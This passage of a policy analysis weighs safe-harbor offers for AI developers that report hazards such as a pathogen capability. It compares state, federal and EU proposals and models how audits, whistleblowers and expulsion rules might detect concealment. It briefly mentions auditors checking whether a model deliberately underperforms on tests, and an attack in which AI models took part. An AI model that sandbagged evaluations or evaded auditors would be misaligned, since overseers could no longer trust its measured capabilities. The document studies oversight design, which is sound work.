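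careful: 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.8 − 1 = −0.72

careless: 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 4 − 1 = −3.2.

Neither the careful developer nor the careless one would pay for an audit just for its value in court. But if an audit improved a developer's reputation by an amount between 0.72 and 3.2, only the careful developer would get one. A clause that offers so little could therefore separate careful developers from careless ones better than immunity would, because careless developers would gain less from it and still have something to lose.

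The result depends on the auditor. If a lenient auditor gave the careless developer a 90% chance of a clean audit, that developer's expected gain would rise from −3.2 to 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 − 1, or 0.4. It would then get audited even without a benefit to its reputation, while the careful developer would still need one. A large enough reputational benefit would also lead both developers to get audited, whoever the auditor was.

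No developer can use the clause yet, because California must first identify the standards and recognize qualified auditors. The law gives the state until January 2028 to prepare for both steps. On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order that set an earlier deadline of May 2027 for publishing the criteria.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July 2026. It would regulate the leading developers directly and would not protect them from lawsuits.

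The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organization to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Violators could be fined up to $1 million a day.

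The bill does give these verification organizations broad immunity. If a model that one of them had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the organization only over deaths and serious injuries from its own willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. In the pathogen case, the families could sue the developer but would almost certainly lose against the organization that had approved its precautions. The immunity removes one reason for these organizations to assess models carefully, and leaves the Commerce Department to discipline careless ones, which it could do by revoking their licenses. Supporters could argue that no firm would take on such work without immunity, because one mistake might bankrupt it.

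Developers would get some lesser benefits. Assessment reports that the government received would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. Incident reports would go through a confidential channel. A reasonable mistake made in good faith wouldn't break the rule against false statements in a developer's published reports. The bill would also bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations on developers.

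That last provision wouldn't stop ordinary lawsuits, because the bill leaves states free to enforce generally applicable laws, such as negligence law. A developer would escape some state paperwork but remain liable for a disaster.

Developers couldn't opt out of the FRONTIER Act's requirements, so inspections, rather than voluntary participation, would have to identify the careless ones. Illinois's SB 315 likewise requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. OpenAI had sought immunity in Illinois but was also willing to accept mandatory audits there.

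In September the bill was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let states keep laws stronger than the federal one. Ten days later she had not released the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and the bill will have to start again if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January.

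### The EU's code of practice

The European Union already offers developers legal advantages through a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code sets out one way to meet the duties that the EU's AI Act places on every company that supplies a general-purpose AI model in Europe. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most powerful models.

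A company that signs the code can follow it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way and can expect more requests for information. When setting a fine, the Commission must also consider the company's commitments under the code. During the first year, before the Commission could impose fines, the AI Office promised to treat signatories that hadn't yet met every commitment as acting in good faith. Signing doesn't protect a company from lawsuits by people it has harmed.

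In return, a signatory with a powerful model has to adopt a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on the model before releasing it, generally use outside evaluators, and report serious incidents. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models itself. This makes compliance with the code harder to fake than compliance with any American offer that relies on published documents. The code also gives a regulator hazard evidence before anyone has been hurt.

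A careless developer still has good reasons to sign. The AI Act applies to it either way, with the same fines, so it can't avoid scrutiny by not signing. If it plans to do as little as possible, it may prefer a familiar checklist and a regulator that initially assumes good faith.

More than two dozen companies had signed the whole code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others were small companies that had no model powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply to them. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any of the code, and no Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories.

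Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the code would harm innovation and the copyright chapter was an overreach. Google signed despite complaining that the code might slow AI in Europe, depart from EU copyright law and expose trade secrets.

### Did refusal reveal carelessness?

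The Future of Life Institute's grades for risk assessment are some evidence that it did. The three developers with the best grades (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had all signed the whole code, while Meta and xAI did worse and the three Chinese companies failed. Mistral was the exception, since it signed but failed.

So a regulator that knew only whether a developer had signed would have done better than chance at telling careful developers from careless ones. But it would have ranked Mistral above Meta, which got the better grade. Chinese companies may also have stayed off the list for reasons unrelated to safety, such as doing little business in Europe or having a different relationship with their government. The three signatories with the best grades had published detailed safety frameworks before the code existed, so the regulator could have identified them without the code.

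Legal strategy probably explains more of Meta's refusal. Authors were suing the company for training AI on their books, and a promise about copyright could have been awkward in that lawsuit. A company that expects to argue with regulators about what the AI Act means also keeps more of its arguments if it hasn't agreed to a detailed interpretation. Meta could have refused for these reasons whether or not it tested its models carefully.

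Meta's stated objections to the text may also have been sincere. But Google had similar objections and still signed, so disagreement alone can't explain Meta's refusal. Apparently Google thought the legal benefits were worth the trouble and Meta didn't. The companies may have differed in their legal positions, their willingness to fight European regulators, or how much safety work they would have had to add, and a regulator can't tell which from the refusal.

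xAI's decision is a little more informative, because it could accept one chapter and reject the others. A company that wanted to avoid safety obligations would hardly have chosen the safety chapter. If the code had been all or nothing, xAI might have refused it over copyright, and outsiders might have taken that as a refusal to do safety work. A safe harbor for hazard evidence should therefore avoid bundling unrelated demands with its safety conditions.

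xAI signed the safety chapter but weakened its own framework at about the same time, so its signature didn't show that it was careful. Under SB 3444, that signature would apparently have been one route to immunity from lawsuits in Illinois, as long as xAI also had a suitable protocol of its own.

### The offers compared

| Offer | Protection | Price of entry | Who checks | Could a careless developer qualify cheaply? | Status |
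|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Immunity for the largest disasters unless intentional or reckless | Safety protocol and transparency report, with the EU code or a federal testing agreement as alternatives | Nobody beforehand, a court after a disaster | Yes, with a vague protocol | Returned to the Assignments committee in May 2026 |
| RISE Act | Immunity for errors while a professional uses the system | Published model card, specification and known failures | Nobody beforehand, a court after an injury | Yes, since little testing leaves little to disclose | Introduced in June 2025 |
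| SB 813, March 2025 version | Near immunity for certified systems | Certification | Private certifiers that the attorney general designates | Yes, if certifiers compete by being lenient | Replaced in April 2025 |
| SB 813, April 2025 version | Weak presumption of due care | Certification | Same private certifiers | Yes, if certifiers are lenient, but for little benefit | Gone by June 2026 |
| SB 813, final law | An audit is relevant evidence in court | An audit to an identified standard | An auditor that the developer may pay | Only with a lenient auditor, since a bad audit can be used against it | Signed in September 2026, standards still to come |
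| FRONTIER Act | Confidentiality, but no protection from lawsuits | None, because participation is mandatory | Auditors, licensed verification organizations and the Commerce Department | It can't opt out, so the question is whether inspectors catch it | In committee, with a revision outlined in November 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Easier proof of compliance and possibly lower fines | Signing, plus safety reports for the most powerful models | The AI Office | Yes for small developers, less easily for those with the most powerful models | In operation, with fines possible since August 2026 |

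## What would auditors have to verify?

A developer that joined a safe harbor after finding the pathogen hazard might make four claims to the regulator: that it has a published safety framework, that it ran the biology tests the framework requires before releasing the model, that those tests were good enough to find a dangerous capability, and that it has reported every serious hazard it knows about. An auditor could confirm in a few minutes that the framework exists, but could never be certain that the developer had reported every serious hazard it knew about.

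### Four claims and the access they need

| Developer's claim | What an auditor needs | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| It has a safety framework | The document | Whether anyone follows it |
| It followed the framework | Test logs, records of release decisions, private interviews with staff | Lapses in releases the auditor didn't examine |
| Its tests were good enough to find the hazard | The model, including versions without safeguards, and details of the tests | Dangerous abilities that only a more skilled tester could bring out |
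| It withheld nothing serious | All models, internal logs, computing records and staff | Anything the developer hid well or never wrote down |

An auditor can check whether the developer followed its framework by comparing the dates in the test logs with the release date, reading the record of the release decision, and asking the testers privately whether anyone pressed them to finish early. The interviews matter because a company can write a tidy record afterwards. Someone who knew little about biology could do much of this work.

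Judging the tests themselves takes specialists who can use the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors recommend giving auditors versions of a model without its safeguards, to show how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed. Auditors would choose their own methods instead of just repeating the developer's, and the developer would promise not to look at the auditors' questions or train on them. Auditors would also check whether the model was deliberately doing badly on the tests.

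Even a good test leaves some doubt. If an auditor tries 300 times to get help with a pathogen and fails every time, the success rate of such attempts is probably below 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would withstand all 300 only about 5% of the time. But the rate could easily be 0.5%, and then about five of every 1,000 similar attempts by the public would succeed. More skilled attackers might succeed more often.

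The claim that the developer withheld nothing is even harder to verify, because an auditor can't ask for a record without knowing it exists. The testers might have reported the pathogen result in a conversation, or the developer might have hired outside biologists and left their report with a law firm. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests looking for omissions by sampling logs at random, comparing a company's public and private documents, and checking how it used its computing power. If a company used far more computing power than its listed projects needed, it may have trained a model it hasn't mentioned. A biology test needs very little computing power, though, so rough accounts are more likely to reveal a hidden model than a hidden test result. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors would hold that against it.

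However long an auditor searches without finding anything, the developer may have hidden something elsewhere. The search only makes that less likely.

### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four levels by how much an outsider can rely on them. Its cost figures are rough estimates, and its dates for the two highest levels depend on large investments in research.

| Level | Time | Access | What it can't detect | Cost | Feasible |
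|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of one system's models, plus a few internal documents | Intentional concealment, or gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months | Deeper access to key systems, samples of logs, interviews with staff | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
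| 3, high | Several years | All models, and authority to examine any process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Several co-authors work for organizations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to gain from demand for audits, but they are frank about what audits can't do.

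The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An audit at that level can expose sloppy testing, gaps between policy and practice, and test results that a company picked because they look good. That would catch many careless developers. But the auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so they could miss a developer that joins a safe harbor and secretly ignores its conditions. Only the third level is designed to catch most concealment, and the paper calls it very difficult at present.

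Auditors can also assess one model correctly but miss risks elsewhere in the company. They might approve a well-guarded public model while a more dangerous one runs inside the company with fewer safeguards. An unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so an audit of OpenAI's products alone could have missed that model. Approval can go out of date within days if the developer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. The paper therefore recommends that auditors examine whole companies and automatically withdraw their conclusions when something important changes.

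### What an audit plan can detect

A safe harbor depends on how likely auditors are to detect concealed hazards, and their audit plan determines that probability, at least roughly. In a hypothetical audit, the auditors read a random 20% of a developer's incident records and recognize half of the concealed hazards they come across. If the developer has concealed one hazard, the auditors have a 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% chance of finding it. If the developer has concealed seven, and the chances of finding each are independent, the auditors have a 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, chance of finding at least one.

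This audit would probably expose a developer that habitually conceals hazards, but a developer that conceals one would escape detection nine times in ten. At that detection probability, only a fine above $160 million would deter the pretender in the earlier example. One concealed hazard may also be much worse than seven, because a developer could honestly report dozens of minor problems and hide only the pathogen result.

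A clean audit would give the regulator very little information about whether a developer had hidden a single hazard. If the regulator put the chance at 30% before the audit, a clean result would lower its estimate only to 28%.

Auditors can do better by choosing which records to read. If 100 of a developer's 1,000 records concern biology, and the auditors have time to read 200, they could read all the biology records and 100 of the others. Their chance of finding a concealed biological hazard would rise to 50%, while their chance of finding any other kind would fall to about 6%. A developer that knew the plan would file its pathogen result under another heading, so the auditors would have to keep the plan secret and vary it.

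Repeated audits also help. If the developer has to keep its records and a new team takes a fresh sample every year, the chance of finding a single concealed hazard within five years is 41%.

The 52% is too high if the developer hid all seven hazards in the same way. If the records of all seven are in one folder, and the auditors have a 20% chance of opening it, their chance of finding any of the hazards is at most 20%. If the developer kept the hazards out of its records altogether, reading more records won't help.

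AI could let auditors read far more than 20% of the records. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. In the invented example, reading every record would raise the detection probability only to 50%, because the auditors would still fail to recognize half of the concealed hazards. A model might miss even more if it shared the weaknesses of the models whose logs it was reading.

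The assumption that auditors recognize half of the concealed hazards they see is also a guess. A regulator could test it by planting fake ones in material the auditors will see, with the agreement of a few people at the developer, and counting how many the auditors recognize. If they recognize only one in 20, the chance of catching a single concealment is 1%, not 10%.

Money limits how much auditors can search. A $1 million audit budget would pay for less than two days of the log review that OpenAI ran after the Hugging Face attack.

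### Who may audit in California and Illinois

California's SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for designating independent verification organizations. Under the final text, as GovBuddy reproduces it, applicants must submit their qualifications and proposed methods. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and reaches its conclusions free from its client's control. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example if an auditor misrepresents something in a report.

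A companion law, AB 1405, will require everyone who audits compliance with California's AI laws to register from 2029. According to Mondaq, auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who had major responsibility for the same matter at the client in the past 12 months. Their reports must describe the audit's limitations.

Registered auditors will mostly review documents and procedures to check whether a company has the internal controls that state law requires. The organizations that SB 813 designates need expertise in assessing AI risks, which should make them better at judging tests. But SB 813 gives them no right to see anything, so a developer can decide what to show them, and it doesn't have to hire one at all.

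Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits, due to start in 2028. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Auditors must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and list the information they reviewed. State officials can read the full reports, while the public gets a summary.

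These audits still check compliance with the developer's own framework. If that framework requires only a weak biology test, an auditor could truthfully report that the developer complied. A safe harbor that relied on such a report would protect a developer whose tests couldn't have found the pathogen hazard.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that SB 813 sets weak entry standards for auditors. The bill's text gives this some support, since it lists factors for the agency to consider but sets no minimum for any of them. The registration rules in AB 1405 also seem undemanding, because an auditor mainly has to describe its services, procedures and any certifications. But the agency has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organizations, and it could still make them strict.

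Strict criteria would leave fewer auditors to choose from. The California Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405. These groups represent companies that would face audits, so they have a reason to emphasize the shortage, but it seems real. The six companies that signed the White House Accord promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026 and will compete for many of the same experts.

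A regulator could ease the shortage by using different auditors for different claims. Accounting firms could check that a developer followed its procedures, leaving the few people who understand both biology and AI free to judge the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a lead auditor bring in specialists as subcontractors. It also proposes letting people who recently worked for AI companies do narrow technical jobs, but not lead the audit.

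### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

SB 813 lets a company pay its auditor at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rule stops the company from paying extra for a clean report, but the company can still hire a different auditor the next year after an unfavorable one.

Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Auditors also have very few labs as potential clients. Rules in other industries often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that worked only for the six Accord companies and charged them equally would get about 17% of its fees from each.

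Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked state officials and outside experts for stronger measures by 16 November. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out that day, according to the UA.News article *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites Anadolu Agency. Newsom announced the report two days later.

The report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Verification organizations would need a license, which the state could revoke if they lacked independence or expertise. They would get sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings. California would also consider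 having the state assign auditors to companies.

Having the state assign auditors would deal with the payment problem better than SB 813's rule does. The company could still pay, but an auditor that reported a serious hazard wouldn't risk losing the client. However, the state might assign a weak auditor to a company that would have hired a better one.

None of this is binding without new legislation. According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted a bill and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it before he leaves office.

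### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised something similar. Anthropic soon announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. That could ease the shortage of auditors, but Accenture also helps companies deploy AI, so it may not want to discourage them from using it. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

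Anthropic had kept part of its promise by 15 October. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch.

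The METR team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. The architecture details probably matter least for hazard evidence. Without customer data, the team may be unable to check how people have actually misused a model. A dishonest company could also hide worrying test results by having its lawyers commission the tests and then claiming that the results were confidential legal advice. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this, but a safe harbor would need a rule against it, such as one that lets developers keep their lawyers' advice private but requires them to hand over test results.

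METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in a few narrow categories, but METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material. These terms followed some disagreement. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

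Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published a pilot review of one of Anthropic's risk reports and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. Evaluators with SecureBio's level of access investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Readers of a favorable review therefore can't tell whether the company would have allowed an unfavorable one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions that METR had also reviewed several of the risk reports before its staff began working inside the company.

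Anthropic's own policy requires much less. According to Williams and Freund, it requires an outside review only if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers its report "significantly redacted". They describe the first condition as a very high bar, and the second lets Anthropic decide whether it has hidden enough from the public to need a reviewer. METR has much more access than the policy requires, but Anthropic chose to grant it and could presumably end it.

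The dispute over publication matters less for a safe harbor than for public trust. A regulator could receive the full findings in confidence, as California's experts recommend, while the public read a redacted version. Auditors could work on the developer's premises or on its computers, so sensitive files would stay with the developer. These arrangements answer most of the objection about trade secrets, but developers would have to trust the regulator.

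Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station at large banks, but Krell replies that those banks get whole teams with decades of established practice behind them.

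Six people probably can't check everything. In the hypothetical audit, they might recognize more than half of the concealed hazards they saw, but they would see far less than 20% of the records. They can also hear from colleagues at lunch about problems that no sample of records would show, though the arrangement is too new for anyone to know how often that will happen.

### Employees as a separate check

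Employees, as well as auditors, might expose a concealed hazard. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report certain risks or violations, and exempts their reports from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature. An earlier version of the bill would also have required independent audits from 2030. Lawmakers dropped that requirement to address opponents' concerns, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in 2025.

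In another invented example, 12 employees know about the pathogen result, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Combined with an audit that has a 10% chance of finding the hazard, this raises the probability of detection to 51% and lowers the fine needed to deter the pretender from $160 million to about $15 million.

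Colleagues don't really decide independently. If all twelve own valuable shares in the company, or all saw what happened to the last person who complained, they may all stay silent. The developer could also tell fewer people about the hazard. If only three know, the chance that one of them reports it falls to 14%. But fewer people could then fix the problem, and an auditor who noticed that hardly anyone could see the biology results would have a reason to ask for them.

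California's experts recommend extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. This could be especially useful for biological hazards, because a developer may hire outside biologists for a few months of testing. These biologists would know what the tests found and might have less to lose than permanent staff.

Employees can also point auditors to records that a random sample would probably miss. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends protected channels for this at the highest levels of assurance, along with rewards for people who come forward. Employees can also tell auditors when nobody has looked for a hazard, though they can't report the hazard itself.

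## When should protection be lost, and who should bear the costs?

Once an auditor or an employee has exposed a hidden hazard, the regulator has to decide what the developer loses. Careless developers will take the risk and join the safe harbor if the loss is small, but careful developers will stay out if it is large and the regulator sometimes makes mistakes.

### What should trigger revocation

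Suppose a developer in the safe harbor finds that its model can guide a novice through growing a pathogen, and reports this the same week. The news leaks, and politicians demand that the regulator expel the developer for building the model. If the regulator gives in, the next developer with a similar result will probably not report it.

In the invented example, membership brings a careful developer benefits worth $12 million. If reporting a serious hazard led to certain expulsion, the report would cost the developer the full $12 million. Hiding the hazard, with a 10% chance of detection, would cost it only $1.2 million on average. Reporting would become the better choice only if the regulator added a fine of more than $108 million for hiding hazards. If the developer could report the hazard and remain a member, the expected loss of $1.2 million from hiding it would be enough to make it report,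 as long as the report did it no other harm. Penalties therefore encourage reporting if they apply to concealed hazards, but discourage it if they apply to reported ones.

A member that reports a hazard still has to correct it. Otherwise it could keep its protection while still selling a dangerous model. But the regulator should be more lenient about a missed deadline than about concealment, because the developer may not know how to remove a dangerous capability. The regulator could require the developer to restrict access to the model within days and allow longer for a permanent fix.

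The rules should also distinguish lies from mistakes. A developer that found a hazard and told the regulator it had found nothing has lied. If it found nothing because its tests were weak, its statement was true, though the developer may have broken a separate condition on test quality. If the regulator treated every mistaken claim as a lie, developers would learn to claim as little as possible.

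A regulator could also wait for actual harm before removing protection. The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general remove a private certifier if a system it had certified caused "significant harm", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Harm is much easier to see than concealment, but it is a poor guide to who was careless. The careless developer in the invented example has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, so a regulator that waited for one would usually never expel it. The careful developer has a 1% chance and might lose its protection through bad luck. A disaster is a good reason to investigate a member, but the regulator should expel it only if investigators find that it broke a condition of the safe harbor.

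The bill's other grounds for removing a certifier included a "materially" misleading plan and "systematic" failure to follow it. Opponents complained that these qualifiers would leave the attorney general powerless against a certifier that was only somewhat misleading. But they would also protect an honest certifier from removal over a trivial error, so a legislature can't simply delete them.

### Past protection and uncovered harms

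Under that version of SB 813, a developer had a defense if its system was certified when the claimant was injured. This rule is easy to apply, but a developer that lied to get its certificate would apparently have kept the defense against claims by anyone injured before the certifier found out.

A pretender is also harder to deter if it can keep past benefits. If the regulator catches it halfway through and it keeps 10 of its 20 in benefits, the fine needed to deter it at a detection probability of 0.5 rises from 16 to 26. Revocation should therefore apply from the first concealment, at least for legal protection, since a regulator can't take back the good publicity.

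Reports that a developer made honestly should stay protected even after it is expelled. Otherwise expulsion would turn all its reports into evidence against it, and a careful developer that worried about wrongful expulsion would report less from the start.

Some harms should fall outside the protection. SB 813 excluded only intentional misconduct, which the committee called an extremely high bar. A safe harbor for hazard evidence could protect a developer's reports about a dangerous capability and still leave the developer liable for any deaths the capability causes. Unlike the EPA's policy, it would cover the most serious discoveries, but developers could still face the lawsuits they fear most.

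### Expelling a careful developer by mistake

A developer might get an alarming result in a biology test, repeat the test, decide that the first result was a fluke, and report only the second. An auditor who later finds the first result missing from the regulator's files might conclude that the developer hid it. A regulator could easily misjudge such a case.

Suppose the regulator wrongly expels 5% of careful members and fines them as if they were pretenders. A careful developer keeps its 12 in benefits with a probability of 0.95 and spends 5 on taking part in any case, so its expected gain is

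0.95 × 12 − 5 − 0.05F = 6.4 − 0.05F.

Deterring the pretender requires a fine of 160 if the detection probability is 0.1. That fine turns the careful developer's gain of 7 into a loss of 1.6, so the careful developer leaves. A fine of 16 is enough if the detection probability is 0.5, and the careful developer still gains 5.6.

If 5% of careful members face wrongful expulsion, they will leave once the fine exceeds 128, and a fine of 128 deters the pretender only if the detection probability is above about 12%. The same calculation for other rates of error gives these limits:

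| Careful members wrongly expelled | Largest fine they will risk | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 688 | 2.5% |
| 5% | 128 | 12% |
| 10% | 58 | 23% |
| 20% | 23 | 42% |

A regulator that catches 10% of pretenders and wrongly expels 5% of careful members can't fix the problem by changing the fine, because any fine large enough to deter pretenders also drives careful developers away. Auditors have to get better at telling the two groups apart, and making them more suspicious of everyone doesn't help. If they caught 20% of pretenders but also accused 10% of careful members, the regulator would still fall short of the 23% it needed to catch.

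Appeals can help keep careful developers in the safe harbor. Suppose an appeal reverses four out of five wrongful expulsions but also lets off one in five of the pretenders that auditors catch. Wrongful expulsions fall from 5% to 1%, and detection falls from 10% to 8%. The fine needed rises from 160 to 205, but the careful developer now gains about 4.8 from joining and stays. The appeal has to come before the developer pays. It should preferably also come before the regulator announces the expulsion, because a company that wins its appeal may not get its customers back. If the public is in danger, the regulator can warn people about the hazard without first deciding whether the developer hid it.

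The regulator could also require less proof to withdraw protection than to impose a fine. It might withdraw protection when concealment seems more likely than not, but impose a fine only when there is strong evidence of deliberate concealment. Careful developers could still lose their benefits through a mistake, but they would rarely be fined as well.

### Do regulators expel members?

All these calculations assume that a regulator expels the pretenders it catches, but the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has often been reluctant to expel members of its voluntary program.

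OSHA set up the Voluntary Protection Programs in 1982 to recognize worksites with exemplary safety, and it exempts members from routine inspections. To join, a site needs a working safety system and an injury rate below its industry's average. Three to five OSHA staff usually spend about four days checking a new site, so joining is much harder than signing any of the AI pledges.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, looked at what happened after workers died at member sites. GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) identified 32 deaths at 30 of these sites between January 2003 and August 2008.

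| What happened to the site | Number of sites |
|---|---|
| Stayed in until its next regular review | 17 |
| Went on conditional status for a year | 5 |
| Withdrew voluntarily | 5 |
| Still awaiting review | 3 |

These outcomes account for all 30 sites, so OSHA apparently hadn't expelled any of them. One of the 17 had three separate deaths. Another site kept "Star" status, the program's highest, after inspectors found ten violations related to a death. Seven of the violations were serious, and one concerned discrepancies in the site's injury records.

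A death doesn't prove that a site was careless, and more than 2,000 sites belonged to the program by 2008. OSHA said that members' average injury rates were about half those of their industries. But GAO found that 12% of sites had at least one three-year average above their industry's, even though a low rate was a key condition of membership. GAO also found, in a sample of sites, that the rate a site reported differed from the rate OSHA found on its visit at 35% of those with available data. One site had reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7.

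The Labor Department's inspector general later found a similar problem. Safety+Health's *OSHA's VPP controls are insufficient* reports that 13% of participants remained members despite above-average injury rates or citations for safety violations. According to ISHN's *OSHA doesn't have sufficient control over VPP program*, OSHA replied that it had generally followed its policies and that most sites were exemplary. The finding and the reply could both be true, since OSHA's policy let sites with high injury rates stay for up to six years.

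The program's structure probably made officials lenient. OSHA's national office gave each region a yearly target for new members, and membership roughly doubled in five years. The regional administrators who had to meet these targets also decided whether to recommend that a site stay in the program after a death. GAO found no record in the program's files of how regional program staff had reached any of those decisions. GAO didn't attribute the lenient decisions to the targets, but officials under pressure to recruit sites have a reason not to expel them.

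The program's main condition of membership, its injury-rate requirement, also punished honest reporting. Some employees told GAO that managers used it to press workers not to report injuries. A safe harbor that expelled AI developers for having too many incidents would put the same pressure on their engineers.

### Why expelling a leading AI developer would be harder

Expelling a leading AI developer from the safe harbor for concealing a hazard would be international news, whereas few people outside a company notice when it loses a workplace-safety award. The developer might be preparing to go public, and government agencies might depend on its models. If the safe harbor had eight members, the regulator would also lose about an eighth of its sources of hazard evidence.

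A safe harbor should not copy the way the US government acted against Anthropic, a leading developer. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on a Friday evening, after Amazon told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Zvi's *AI #173*. The government later reversed its position on Mythos. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a shift toward ad hoc government control, despite fears of stifling innovation and losing America's lead over China.

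Revoking a developer's protection would be milder than a shutdown, because the developer could keep selling its models. Officials should therefore find it easier to do, but the regulator might still never expel an important developer. A government might also use expulsion as political punishment for a company it dislikes, and Anthropic was already in a legal battle with the Pentagon.

A fixed procedure would reduce both risks. Officials who recruit members shouldn't decide whom to expel, and whoever does decide should have to publish the reasons, with any dangerous technical details removed. Membership could also expire automatically unless the regulator renewed it. OSHA's Star sites can stay in the program indefinitely if they meet the requirements, so they remain in it when an official does nothing. Under automatic expiry, an official who wanted to protect a bad member would have to sign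 a renewal and explain it.

### Which costs deter careless developers?

A regulator can also discourage careless developers from posing as careful ones through what it requires of every member. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, examines costly signals in AI, which are statements or actions that would damage the sender's political standing, reputation or finances if the sender backed down. It mainly considers governments, but one case study covers companies that develop and release language models.

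CSET describes four kinds of costly signal. A sender can tie its hands with a public commitment, incur a sunk cost at the start, accept costs in installments later, or incur an up-front cost that it can later offset through its actions. For a safe harbor to separate careful developers from careless ones, the cost must also be higher for careless developers, as Spence's conditions require, and only some costs in these four categories are.

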